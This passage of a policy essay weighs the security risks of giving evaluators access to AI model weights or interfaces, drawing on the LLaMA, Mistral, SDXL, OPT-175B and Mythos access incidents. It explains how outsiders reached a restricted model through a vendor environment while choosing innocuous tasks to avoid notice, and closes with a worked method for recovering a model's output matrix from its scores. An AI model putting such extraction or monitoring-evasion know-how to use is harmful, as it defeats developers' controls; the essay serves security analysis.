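The case that access is not the main danger is stronger when developers are already insecure. If a developer has a 60% chance of losing a model in a given year, giving it to five more holders, each with a 2% chance of losing it, raises the overall chance to only about 64%. If the developer's chance is 10%, the same five holders raise it to 18.6%.

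Even if Howard is right that control must fail in the end, five extra copies could still do a lot of damage by making the loss come sooner. If those yearly chances of 10% and 18.6% never changed, the model would almost certainly get out eventually in both cases. But the average wait would fall from ten years to a little over five, and the chance of a loss within the first two years would rise from 19% to about 34%. The early years matter most, because a ten-year-old model is worth very little to a thief.

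Later writers who share his doubts about control have paid more attention to timing. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* rejects trying to keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors indefinitely, and proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's interview with her, *Helen Toner*, describes a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its becoming widely accessible, which society needs to build resilience. A public leak of a leading model would cut the buffer short, so someone who accepts Toner's view has good reason to worry about leaks, even while agreeing that the capability will spread. A theft by a state that kept the model to itself would shorten the buffer less, though it could be dangerous for other reasons.

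The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* agrees that people may misuse AI, but says that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These controls were somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that doesn't exist for copying a file.

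This is a good reason to doubt that governments could suppress powerful models worldwide without intolerable consequences, but a much weaker reason to be relaxed about who receives a particular model's weights. A company doesn't need a treaty to decline to send a ministry a copy, and companies routinely keep secrets from one another. Bernardi and colleagues make a more moderate version of the same argument. They say that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it hinders good uses as well as bad ones. They want preparation to complement the controls, not replace them.

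### Where the three positions part

People on all three sides could probably agree about a good deal if they agreed on the facts. They differ on five in particular.

- They disagree about what usually happens when a developer shares a model with a limited group. Opponents of access can point to the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Supporters can reply that Meta's approved researchers received copies, which Casper and colleagues would mostly avoid. The two kinds of sharing need separate records.

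- Nobody has settled how much an interface gives away. Casper and colleagues concede that withholding the weights isn't always enough, because some other information about a model's internals may let an auditor reconstruct them. If ordinary prompts already reveal most of what an imitator needs, then evaluators add little to the risk from paying customers. If an imitator needs activations or log-probabilities, evaluators could add a lot.

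- The security objection is strongest if evaluators and governments protect models less well than developers do. Howard thinks insiders of every kind are open to bribery and blackmail. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the work under public supervision, but chiefly because governments find it hard to recruit experts and keep up with the technology, which isn't evidence about who would guard a model best.

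- Supporters of access need the safeguards to work under real conditions, with impatient researchers and determined intruders. Casper and colleagues describe the design of interfaces that are secure, flexible and thorough enough for auditing as an open area of research. A safeguard that evaluators find unusable may push them back towards asking for a copy.

- The cost of a leak depends on how long the attacker would otherwise have waited for an equally good model. If somebody publishes one a few weeks later, Howard's argument is nearly right in practice. If the wait is a year, the leak could use up most of the time that Toner wants society to spend preparing.

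## What happened when weights were shared with a limited group

The usual example in arguments about sharing a model with a chosen group is LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced in February 2023. The models had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. They were base models, so Meta hadn't trained them to refuse anything. Meta invited researchers to apply for access and said it would approve them case by case, CyberScoop reported. Approved researchers could download the weights, which came to about 235 gigabytes for all four models.

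The restriction lasted about a week. A user of the anonymous message board 4chan then posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy for a company to delete.

The leaker doesn't seem to have been careful. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the files contained an identifier unique to the leaker, which might help Meta find the person but wouldn't get the model back. The package apparently also contained the leaker's personal download link, which still worked for a while, so strangers could briefly download the model from the official source as well as from the leaked copy. shawwn (2023), a programmer who made a faster public copy, told The Verge that he had downloaded LLaMA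 from Facebook.

Meta didn't deny the leak. In Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson admitted that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

Meta also sent takedown requests. After one dated 20 March, GitHub, a website where programmers share code, acted against 403 repositories (project folders), made up of one original and other users' copies of it (GitHub, 2023). Some may have held only links or download tools, because Meta objected to helping others download the model as well as to hosting it. One programmer formally disputed Meta's claim at the end of the month. Such takedowns make a model harder to find, but they don't remove copies shared over BitTorrent or saved on people's own disks.

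### What the senators asked, and what misuse they found

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a letter with nine questions and requested answers within nine days (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had assessed the risk of a leak, and what safeguards it had used to prevent one. They also asked what Meta had done since to track the model's spread and misuse.

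The senators asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or a sandbox (a closed environment on Meta's own machines) instead of a copy of the weights. They also asked when Meta considered full access necessary despite the risk.

*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes Meta's vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Without knowing how many researchers Meta approved, nobody outside the company can calculate what fraction of recipients leaked the weights.

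Two years later, the two senators who had pressed Meta on its safeguards introduced the bill that would let the Department of Energy demand weights, but the bill has no rules for storing them.

The senators feared the leaked model would help people commit fraud, write malware, send spam, harass others and invade privacy. Three months after the leak, the misuse they could document was much milder. People had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from it and taken it down soon after release because it gave false information and troubling answers.

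The Tinder users were somewhat deceptive, but Alpaca was a research demonstration that went badly, which isn't really misuse. The Stanford researchers might also have built Alpaca without the leak, since they are the sort of people Meta meant to approve for access.

The senators added that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. This is evidence that the model could be used this way, but not that anyone had done so.

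The senators acknowledged that people had already used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud, although OpenAI had never released its weights. Withholding the weights doesn't prevent misuse, but the senators were right that it lets the developer respond to it.

The leak may have caused harm despite the thin evidence of it by June 2023, because people usually can't tell which model wrote a fraudulent email. Attribution became even harder in July 2023, when Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for general download. A criminal who used Llama 2 would have gained nothing from the leak, but victims could not have told which of the two models was used.

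### Leaks from customers and testers

Business customers can leak models too. Mistral, a French AI company, gave a model to a few business customers, and it leaked in January 2024. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that an unknown user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, around 28 January. Somebody posted a link to it on 4chan the same day.

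Users began to guess where the model came from. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and one researcher wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". (*Quantizing* a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware.) According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it also beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company often published models with little announcement.

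Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He called it an old model, built from Llama 2, that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral finished the model's main training in late September 2023, on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, so the customers can't have held their copies for much more than four months.

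Mensch also said that the leaked copy was *watermarked*, meaning it carried a hidden mark of its origin. He didn't say that the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. It may have, since the prompt format could identify Mistral but not a particular recipient, but the company could also have identified the customer by asking around.

The LLaMA and Mistral cases weaken one objection to sharing copies, which is that a leak can't be traced when every recipient has an identical file. A developer can mark each copy differently, and recipients who know this may be more careful. But the mark only identifies whose copy got out, so if an intruder steals an evaluator's copy, the mark points to the evaluator. A leaker who knows about the mark may also try to remove it.

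Mistral seems to have been fairly relaxed about the loss. Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not ask for the files to be taken down. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user proposed removing the model out of respect for Mistral, and another promised to upload it again if that happened. A company that wanted the model back would have had little chance of recovering it.

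Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 (SDXL 0.9), announced in June 2023, leaked in similar circumstances. Anyone could use it through the company's online service, but only researchers with an academic email address could apply for the weights. The version of the licence that Stability AI attached to the weights was personal to each recipient and prohibited passing them on.

The dated change log in a guide from Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, shows that some testers and community creators also had the model early. By 11 July, at most about three weeks after the announcement, a copy had leaked to torrent sites. Malicious files disguised as the model were also circulating, a danger mainly to people looking for it. On 9 July Civitai noted that Stability AI had opened the downloads to everyone, with restrictions. Two days later people had to apply again,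 but the company was accepting every application.

It isn't clear whether the leak prompted the change. Stability AI had planned a general release for mid-July, so the leak gave people access at most a few weeks early. A recipient may guard a model less carefully when its owner is about to publish it. Even so, Civitai, which had uploaded the model, said it would keep it closed until Stability AI gave permission.

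The first Stable Diffusion had leaked the year before. Stability AI first offered a hosted version and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Customers of the hosted version never received the weights, so the leak must have come from someone who already had them or who had broken in and taken them. The case shows that a leak can cut a staged release short, but on its own it isn't evidence against outside researchers.

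### A theft where nobody had shared the model

NovelAI, a service that generates stories and images, suffered a data breach in October 2022, and its software leaked. NovelAI had not shared the software with a group of approved outsiders, so the breach is a useful comparison with LLaMA and SDXL 0.9.

NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, was still trying to get copies taken down almost two months later. In a takedown notice that GitHub (2022) published at the end of November, it complained about a user who was distributing its "model and development code", for the second time. Anlatan also listed 23 repositories that other users had copied from that user's, and said the original code was in a private repository that the user had no permission to open.

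The NovelAI case shows that a developer can lose a model without an evaluator being involved. Supporters of required access can fairly cite it against anyone who assumes that models would otherwise be perfectly secure. But we can't tell from one case how often developers lose models this way, and NovelAI was a small company whose security may have been very different from a leading laboratory's.

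A more recent theft involved a developer's internal source code and training data, not weights it had shared. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports that a group called TeamPCP stole 450 of Mistral's code repositories and threatened to leak them unless somebody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach connected with a contaminated software development kit, a set of tools for programmers, but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The hackers tried to sell what they stole, whereas the people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's earlier model gave the weights away.

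### Sharing without a clear leak

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019. It published a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, fearing people would use it for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months.

Meanwhile, four research partners studied GPT-2, including the full-size version that OpenAI hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists them as Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

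The four partners may not all have held copies of the model. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI gave partners the model under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text, or both. The Texas researchers were studying text from GPT-2 after further training on specialist data. Having a copy would have made this easier, but OpenAI could have done the training for them.

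The agreement was much stricter than a download form. It limited each partner to approved uses and prohibited sharing the model with anyone else. The partner had to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI a draft of any paper 30 days before submitting it for publication. The partner's liability was unlimited, and the agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* announced the publication of the full model in November 2019. Neither that post nor OpenAI's August post reports a leak from a partner. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Solaiman and colleagues were especially doubtful about detecting skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

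This is the best example here of limited sharing that went well, but it is weak evidence. If each of the four partners held a copy and had a 15% chance of leaking it during the project, which would be alarmingly high, there would still have been about a 52% chance that none of them leaked it (0.85<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.52). The partners also had little to gain from leaking a model that OpenAI expected to publish within months. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one outside group published a similar model before the full release, so people who wanted such a model early had an alternative to getting it from a partner.

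OPT-175B, a Meta base model with 175 billion weights, is a larger test. Meta announced it in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) and offered it to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry under a licence that prohibited commercial use.

According to Meta (2022), more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access by late July 2022, and Meta had granted it to 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories. Meta gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan, and checked each request by hand before sending a download link. These checks can show that someone is probably a real researcher, but not much about whether they will keep a file private or have a secure computer.

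OPT-175B went to 668 recipients, and its weights may have leaked. By October 2023 at the latest, Neko-Institute-of-Science had put a converted copy on Hugging Face as *OPT-175B-NumPy*. The uploader's note refers readers to the licence and describes how much work the conversion took, but doesn't explain where the original files came from or whether Meta had agreed to the upload. The uploader may have been an approved recipient who broke the rules, someone who got the files from one, or a person with permission. Because a leak is possible, OPT-175B can't fairly count as a success for limited sharing.

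Few people seem to have been interested, as the page had only six likes in October 2024. A model this large was hard for hobbyists to use, and the uploader had used about 600 gigabytes of hard disk as makeshift memory just to convert it. LLaMA came in much smaller sizes, and people were eager to try it. The lack of attention to OPT-175B may therefore have had more to do with low demand than with its recipients' care.

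### Comparing the cases

The table covers the releases with enough information for a comparison. The times run from the first limited release, or from the earliest date a recipient could have had the model.

| Model | Outside recipients | Did they hold copies? | Time until a public copy | Route | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Number not public when the senators asked | Yes | About a week | Apparently an approved download, then 4chan and BitTorrent | Identifier in the leaked files |
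| Mistral's early-access model (2024) | A few customers | Yes | About four months at most | A customer's employee | Traced to the customer; copy watermarked, but method of tracing unclear |
| SDXL 0.9 (2023) | Researchers, testers and creators; number unclear | Yes | About three weeks at most | Torrent sites; original source unclear | Unclear |
| NovelAI (2022) | None known | No | Not applicable | Breach of the developer | Unclear |
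| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | Four research partners | Possibly only some | No known leak before publication | None known | Not tested |
| OPT-175B (2022) | 668 organisations by July 2022 | Yes | About 17 months at most, if the upload was a leak | Upload by a third party | Source of the files unclear |

The cases suggest that requiring approval and a licence doesn't keep a popular model private for long when many people can download it. LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 are fairly good evidence of this, because both leaked within weeks. Mistral's leak is more worrying for careful sharing, because the company had shared the model only with a small group of customers it chose itself. But a business customer may have many employees with access to the file, so far more people may be able to leak it than the number of organisations suggests.

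If each of OPT-175B's 668 recipients had a 0.5% chance of losing or leaking the model in a year, and these chances were independent, the probability of at least one loss would be about 97%. With four recipients, it would be only 2%. The 0.5% rate is invented, but sending a model to four vetted evaluators by law is clearly very different from Meta's sharing of OPT-175B. The comparison would be much closer if the law led to access for hundreds of university groups.

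The number of people with access is only part of the difference. GPT-2's partners also had stricter terms and fewer reasons to leak, and they may not have had a copy of the weights. There are too few cases to separate these effects.

### What is missing from the record

A leak rate calculated from the table would be too high, because journalists report leaks but have no reason to report that a university studied a model for six months and then deleted it.

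Suppose developers share weights in 100 separate arrangements. Ten end in public leaks, thieves quietly take the model in five, and 85 are uneventful. If the public hears about all ten leaks but only ten of the arrangements that seem to have gone well, half of the known cases are leaks. The true rate is 10% for public leaks and 15% for leaks and thefts combined, so the known cases would exaggerate the danger several times over, even though none of the quiet thefts are counted.

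The absence of a known leak is reasonable evidence that nobody published a model, but poor evidence that nobody stole it. A hobbyist who leaks a model wants people to download it, so the leak is public almost by definition. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model from a recipient's computer wants to keep the theft secret, perhaps even from the recipient. The public history of OPT-175B would not reveal whether this had happened to one of its 668 holders.

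The developers in these cases also weren't trying very hard to keep their weights private. Stability AI was weeks from releasing its model, Mistral described its own distribution as fairly open, and Blumenthal and Hawley pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. It would be unfair to assume that an evaluator given the weights of a leading closed model, under contract and with regular security checks, would behave like an applicant who was sent a download link. Leading developers also don't have to give outsiders the weights. Anthropic, for instance, shared Claude Mythos Preview through an interface.

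On the other hand, a current frontier model would be a more valuable target than LLaMA was in 2023, when criminals had limited use for it and a well-funded state could have trained something similar. A frontier model would attract more capable thieves, who might get past rules strict enough to stop an over-enthusiastic employee.

No law required these releases, so the developers could choose who received the weights. A mandate might take that choice away. None of the recipients who leaked a model was a regulator, and there is no good reason to assume that a regulator would be as careless as LLaMA's leaker or as reliable as GPT-2's partners seem to have been.

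## What happened when restricted models were shared through an interface

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too good at breaking into software for general release. It kept the weights and let a small set of approved organisations use the model remotely. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that people Anthropic hadn't approved were using it the same day.

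### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing and intended it to let the makers and operators of important software find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions about 40 other organisations. There was no full public list. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) relays a report that CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, had no access.

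The outsiders belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. One of them had permission to use some Anthropic models through a company that had hired that person to help evaluate them. The group then used what it knew about Anthropic's other models to guess where Mythos was hosted. These details come from Bloomberg's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

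Some of the group's knowledge came from an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps several AI companies train their models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, intruders allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor after TeamPCP, the group that stole Mistral's source code, had compromised an open-source tool that Mercor used. Details about Anthropic in the stolen data then helped people with a contractor's account find a model they weren't supposed to use. As far as anyone has reported, nobody involved had to break into Anthropic's own systems.

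The outsiders gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they did use Mythos. Most other details come from one unnamed person, who seems to have been the contractor. This person said the group was curious about new models and had no wish to cause havoc. The person also said the group had never asked Mythos for help with cybersecurity, and had given it tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. This may be true, but someone who has helped friends use a forbidden model has an obvious reason to say so. The same person said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

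Anthropic confirmed less than this. It told Reuters (2026) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning an outside supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that supplier's environment. This doesn't contradict the claim about other unreleased models, since the group may have reached those through the same environment. It is only mildly reassuring, because someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could have got it inside that environment.

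None of these reports alleges that anyone stole the weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses the word "leaked", but describes people running the model on machines they didn't control. This unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks, from 7 April until Bloomberg published its story on 21 April.

Both sides of the argument about required access can cite this case. The contractor had permission because of work evaluating models, which is uncomfortably close to what a law would require developers to let outsiders do. But the contractor worked for a supplier that Anthropic had chosen, and Anthropic would presumably have used suppliers even without a law requiring outside access. A developer that refused every independent evaluator would have the same weakness unless it also stopped using contractors. The case is therefore better evidence that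 evaluation work can expose a model than that a legal duty to provide access would increase the exposure.

It also suggests that the contractor's permission was too broad. Someone hired to evaluate certain models should normally be able to open only those, and knowing where another model is hosted shouldn't be enough to use it. Without an account of how the supplier's systems worked, it is hard to say whether the supplier or Anthropic made this mistake. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes Glasswing as relying on partner and vendor environments "with strong access controls", but at least one vendor's controls seem to have been weaker than that.

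### How many people could use it

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the episode "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people inside the approved companies probably had access, and that each additional person made it more likely that the wrong one would get in.

The formula for several holders shows why he might be right. Suppose 2,000 people can use a model, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of sharing or losing their access. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person does so in a year is about 63%. For ten evaluators with the same individual risk, it is about 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of people matters more than the number of organisations. Glasswing was a tool for securing software, and it was worthwhile only if many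 employees used it. A small team can usually carry out an evaluation.

But Lindner's explanation doesn't quite fit the reported route, which was through an evaluation contractor. Nobody has said that an employee of a Glasswing partner was involved. He also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too, but he gave no evidence. He could be right, since a government's hackers would try much harder than hobbyists to stay hidden, but one group's success doesn't show that another group succeeded.

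### What Anthropic noticed

A developer that serves a model remotely can record who uses it, so in principle it should notice unauthorized users. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, quotes one of the firm's experts, Jake Williams, who took the intruders' access as a sign that Anthropic wasn't detecting them. He argued that lacking excellent detection would be "wildly irresponsible" if Mythos were really as dangerous as Anthropic implied.

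Williams was inferring this from news coverage. Anthropic could have noticed the group earlier and watched it quietly, although its statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests it didn't. On 23 April, two days after the story appeared, Quiroz-Gutierrez was still repeating Bloomberg's account that the group had access. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the result of its investigation, so the public doesn't know when the group lost access, what the logs contained, or whether the unnamed source told the truth about how the group used the model.

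Software that scans prompts for signs of hacking would probably have ignored the group's request to build a website. Records of which accounts connected, from where and to which model would have been more likely to expose the group. A developer can keep these connection records without reading an evaluator's prompts, but the Commission's power to have logging disabled covers any logging that could track its access, so using that power might remove both the connection records and the prompt scanning.

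### GPT-4's base model

GPT-4 is probably the closest real case to the limited base-model access that a law might require. OpenAI let some outsiders query the base version while keeping the weights to itself. There is little evidence about how this worked.

In an online discussion of outside access in 2026, one commenter, who said they were relying on memory, recalled that OpenAI had given out access to the GPT-4 base model liberally and that outsiders could have got credentials by sending an informal message. According to the commenter, most didn't care about the base model because it was much less useful than the finished assistant. The commenter added that companies were far less generous with helpful-only versions, and another participant agreed.

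At least some people outside OpenAI used the model. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested it alongside ordinary assistants in a simulated war game in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many outsiders received access, what terms they accepted or how it checked them. There is no well-known case of anyone misusing the model.

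If OpenAI really did hand out a leading base model so casually and nothing terrible followed, then giving one to a few vetted evaluators through an interface doesn't sound reckless. This is only limited support for required access, though. Anyone who used the base model to produce fraudulent emails or malware had no reason to announce it, and OpenAI might not have told the public if it had found out. GPT-4 was also much less capable of helping with a serious attack than Mythos is, so carelessness with it would have mattered less.

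The commenter's remark about usefulness may be the most informative part. A criminal with a stolen key to GPT-4's base model had to coax an awkward text predictor into helping, while anyone could use the public assistant, which often needed only a jailbreak. A helpful-only version, which the EU Code can entitle evaluators to use, is easy to use and needs no jailbreak, so the lack of incidents with GPT-4's base model probably makes the Code's arrangement look safer than it is.

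Companies have also become stricter. One participant in the same discussion said that outsiders can no longer easily get non-public models from leading developers, and that access may now need government approval.

### Testers and employees who exposed access

People with legitimate access to a restricted model can also share it. In November 2024, a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a web page that let anyone make videos with it. In an open letter, they protested that OpenAI was using hundreds of artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI paused the testers' access after about three hours.

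Like the LLaMA leaker the year before, the artists had permission to use a model and decided that strangers should have it too. The leaked LLaMA files are still in circulation, but the Sora page stopped working the same day because it only passed requests to OpenAI's machines. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers about two weeks later, so even a longer exposure might not have harmed the company much.

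Vetting might not have prevented the Sora episode, because the artists were real artists, as they had claimed, and nobody had hacked them. They had a grievance against the company. An evaluator who thinks a developer is hiding a dangerous result could have a much more serious grievance, and might feel justified in showing the public what the model does. The pause also affected other testers, who had done nothing wrong.

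Access exposed by accident can stay open much longer than access shared in protest. In 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that people had accidentally left two keys to models made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in code on GitHub. An xAI employee exposed the first key. GitGuardian, a company that looks for such mistakes, found that this key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok. GitGuardian warned the employee at the beginning of March, but the key still worked at the end of April.

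The second key came from an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body, and gave access to at least 52 xAI models. The employee's code disappeared from GitHub in July after a warning, but the key still worked when Krebs published his report. Removing the page stopped new people from finding the key there, but anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

Krebs reported that the keys were exposed, which doesn't prove that a stranger used either one. xAI could have disabled the first key in minutes, but it kept working for about two months after the warning, which shows that being able to revoke access only helps if someone does it. The cases also suggest that neither developers nor governments can assume their own staff will be careful. The government employee wasn't evaluating xAI's models for a regulator, but a regulator's staff could expose the same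 kind of key in the same way.

### The trade in stolen accounts

Someone who steals an evaluator's login could easily find a buyer. Google's threat researchers found underground markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The most expensive personal subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude cost up to $200 a month, so at the largest discount a buyer would pay about $6 a month.

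John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, said that *LLM-jacking* had grown considerably in 2026. Security researchers use the term for selling stolen logins to public AI services and for running one's own models on someone else's computers. In one case, a Chinese cyber-espionage team that had previously attacked the United States was responsible, so the interest extends beyond petty criminals.

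Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded the requests it received. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or checking for exposed settings. Because one program can send thousands of requests, the total shows that a lot of searching goes on but is weak evidence of how many real models have been hijacked.

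The hijackers use other people's accounts because the victim pays the bill, investigators see the victim's name, and if the AI company bans the account, the hijackers lose nothing of their own. Stolen accounts in this market mostly give access to products that anybody could buy. An evaluator's account with the safeguards off would be worth more to them, because honest customers can't buy that version.

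Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. They can do this because ordinary accounts are plentiful, which also makes blocking them one at a time a rather weak defence. But if a developer has given unfiltered access to eight evaluators, a seller who loses one stolen login has no ready replacement. The developer can also watch eight accounts far more closely than millions. So the market makes an evaluator's login a more tempting target, but revoking it should work much better than revoking a customer's.

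Ordinary customers aren't a uniform basis for comparison either. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, which summarises the risks Anthropic disclosed before selling shares to the public, reports the company's warning that its checks on customers vary with how they access its models. An evaluator who has passed a background check may be safer than a customer who hasn't, but the evaluator's version of the model would be more dangerous if it were stolen or leaked.

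### What a developer can still undo

A developer that keeps the weights can limit how much an intruder uses a model through a stolen login, even before it discovers the theft, but it can't limit the use of stolen weights. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Mythos costs $125 per million output tokens. If Anthropic capped an evaluator's spending at $1,000 a day, an intruder using that evaluator's login could get at most 8 million tokens a day, or 112 million in two weeks. The cap would also limit how much text the intruder could gather for distillation.

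Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a company can withdraw access quickly, and from some users but not others. By late May about 200 organisations in 15 countries had joined Glasswing. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disabled commercial access within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the preview version, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

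For developers, this is a strong argument for interfaces, but a European regulator might draw the opposite conclusion. If the regulator relies on an American company's interface, an order from Washington can end its examination overnight, so it has a good reason to ask for a copy of the weights, the arrangement that most worries security staff.

Closing an account also doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 targets. Anthropic was able to detect the campaign in September 2025 because the hackers were using its service, but a small number of the break-ins had already succeeded.

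How much harm a developer prevents by closing a stolen login depends on how quickly the intruder does harm. Suppose a model is useful to attackers for a year, until they can easily get an equivalent one, and an intruder does the same amount of harm every day. Closing the login after two weeks prevents about 96% of the harm that a stolen copy would have allowed. But if the intruder can do half the harm in the first week, closing it after two weeks prevents less than half.

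The second assumption may be closer to the truth for a model like Mythos. Mozilla used the preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An intruder who found one of them first would still know about it after losing the login, and could use it until Mozilla repaired it and people installed the update.

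## How much of a model can be copied by querying it

An intruder with a stolen login, or a dishonest evaluator, can also try to calculate some of the model's weights from its outputs, or train an imitation on those outputs, and keep the result after losing access. Researchers have calculated weights this way, but only for a small part of any large model. Training an imitation is cruder, and companies appear to be doing it on a very large scale through ordinary customer accounts.

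### Calculating the last layer

The last step of a language model turns an internal list of numbers, or *vector*, into a score for every token that could come next. Researchers call these scores *logits*, and the program converts them into probabilities. If *h* is the internal vector, *W* is a table of weights called the output matrix, and *z* is the list of scores, then

*z* = *W* × *h*

The vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In the smallest LLaMA model, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the list has 32,000, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider can use this difference to recover most of the information in the matrix.

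Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of only four tokens and an internal vector of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its output matrix gives the four tokens scores of *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. An outsider who sees the scores but knows nothing else about the model sends three prompts.

| Prompt | Internal vector (hidden) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
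| C | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The scores for C are the scores for A and B added together. Whatever the outsider tries next, the scores will be some multiple of A's plus some multiple of B's. The outsider can therefore tell that the internal vector has two numbers, because if it had three, they would soon find a list of scores that didn't fit this pattern.

The scores for A and B, written side by side as columns, also form a table with four rows and two columns that can serve as the output matrix. This table equals the real matrix multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table. The outsider can't work out the unknown table from the scores, because a model with internal numbers twice as large and output weights half as large would produce the same scores. The outsider therefore knows the matrix only up to a linear change of coordinates.

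Real models round their numbers, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which new lists added only rounding error. They tried this on six open models whose true sizes they could check, and for five of them they got the vector's length right to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They also reconstructed the output matrices, and for the largest LLaMA model the error was about 400 times smaller than a random matrix would have given.

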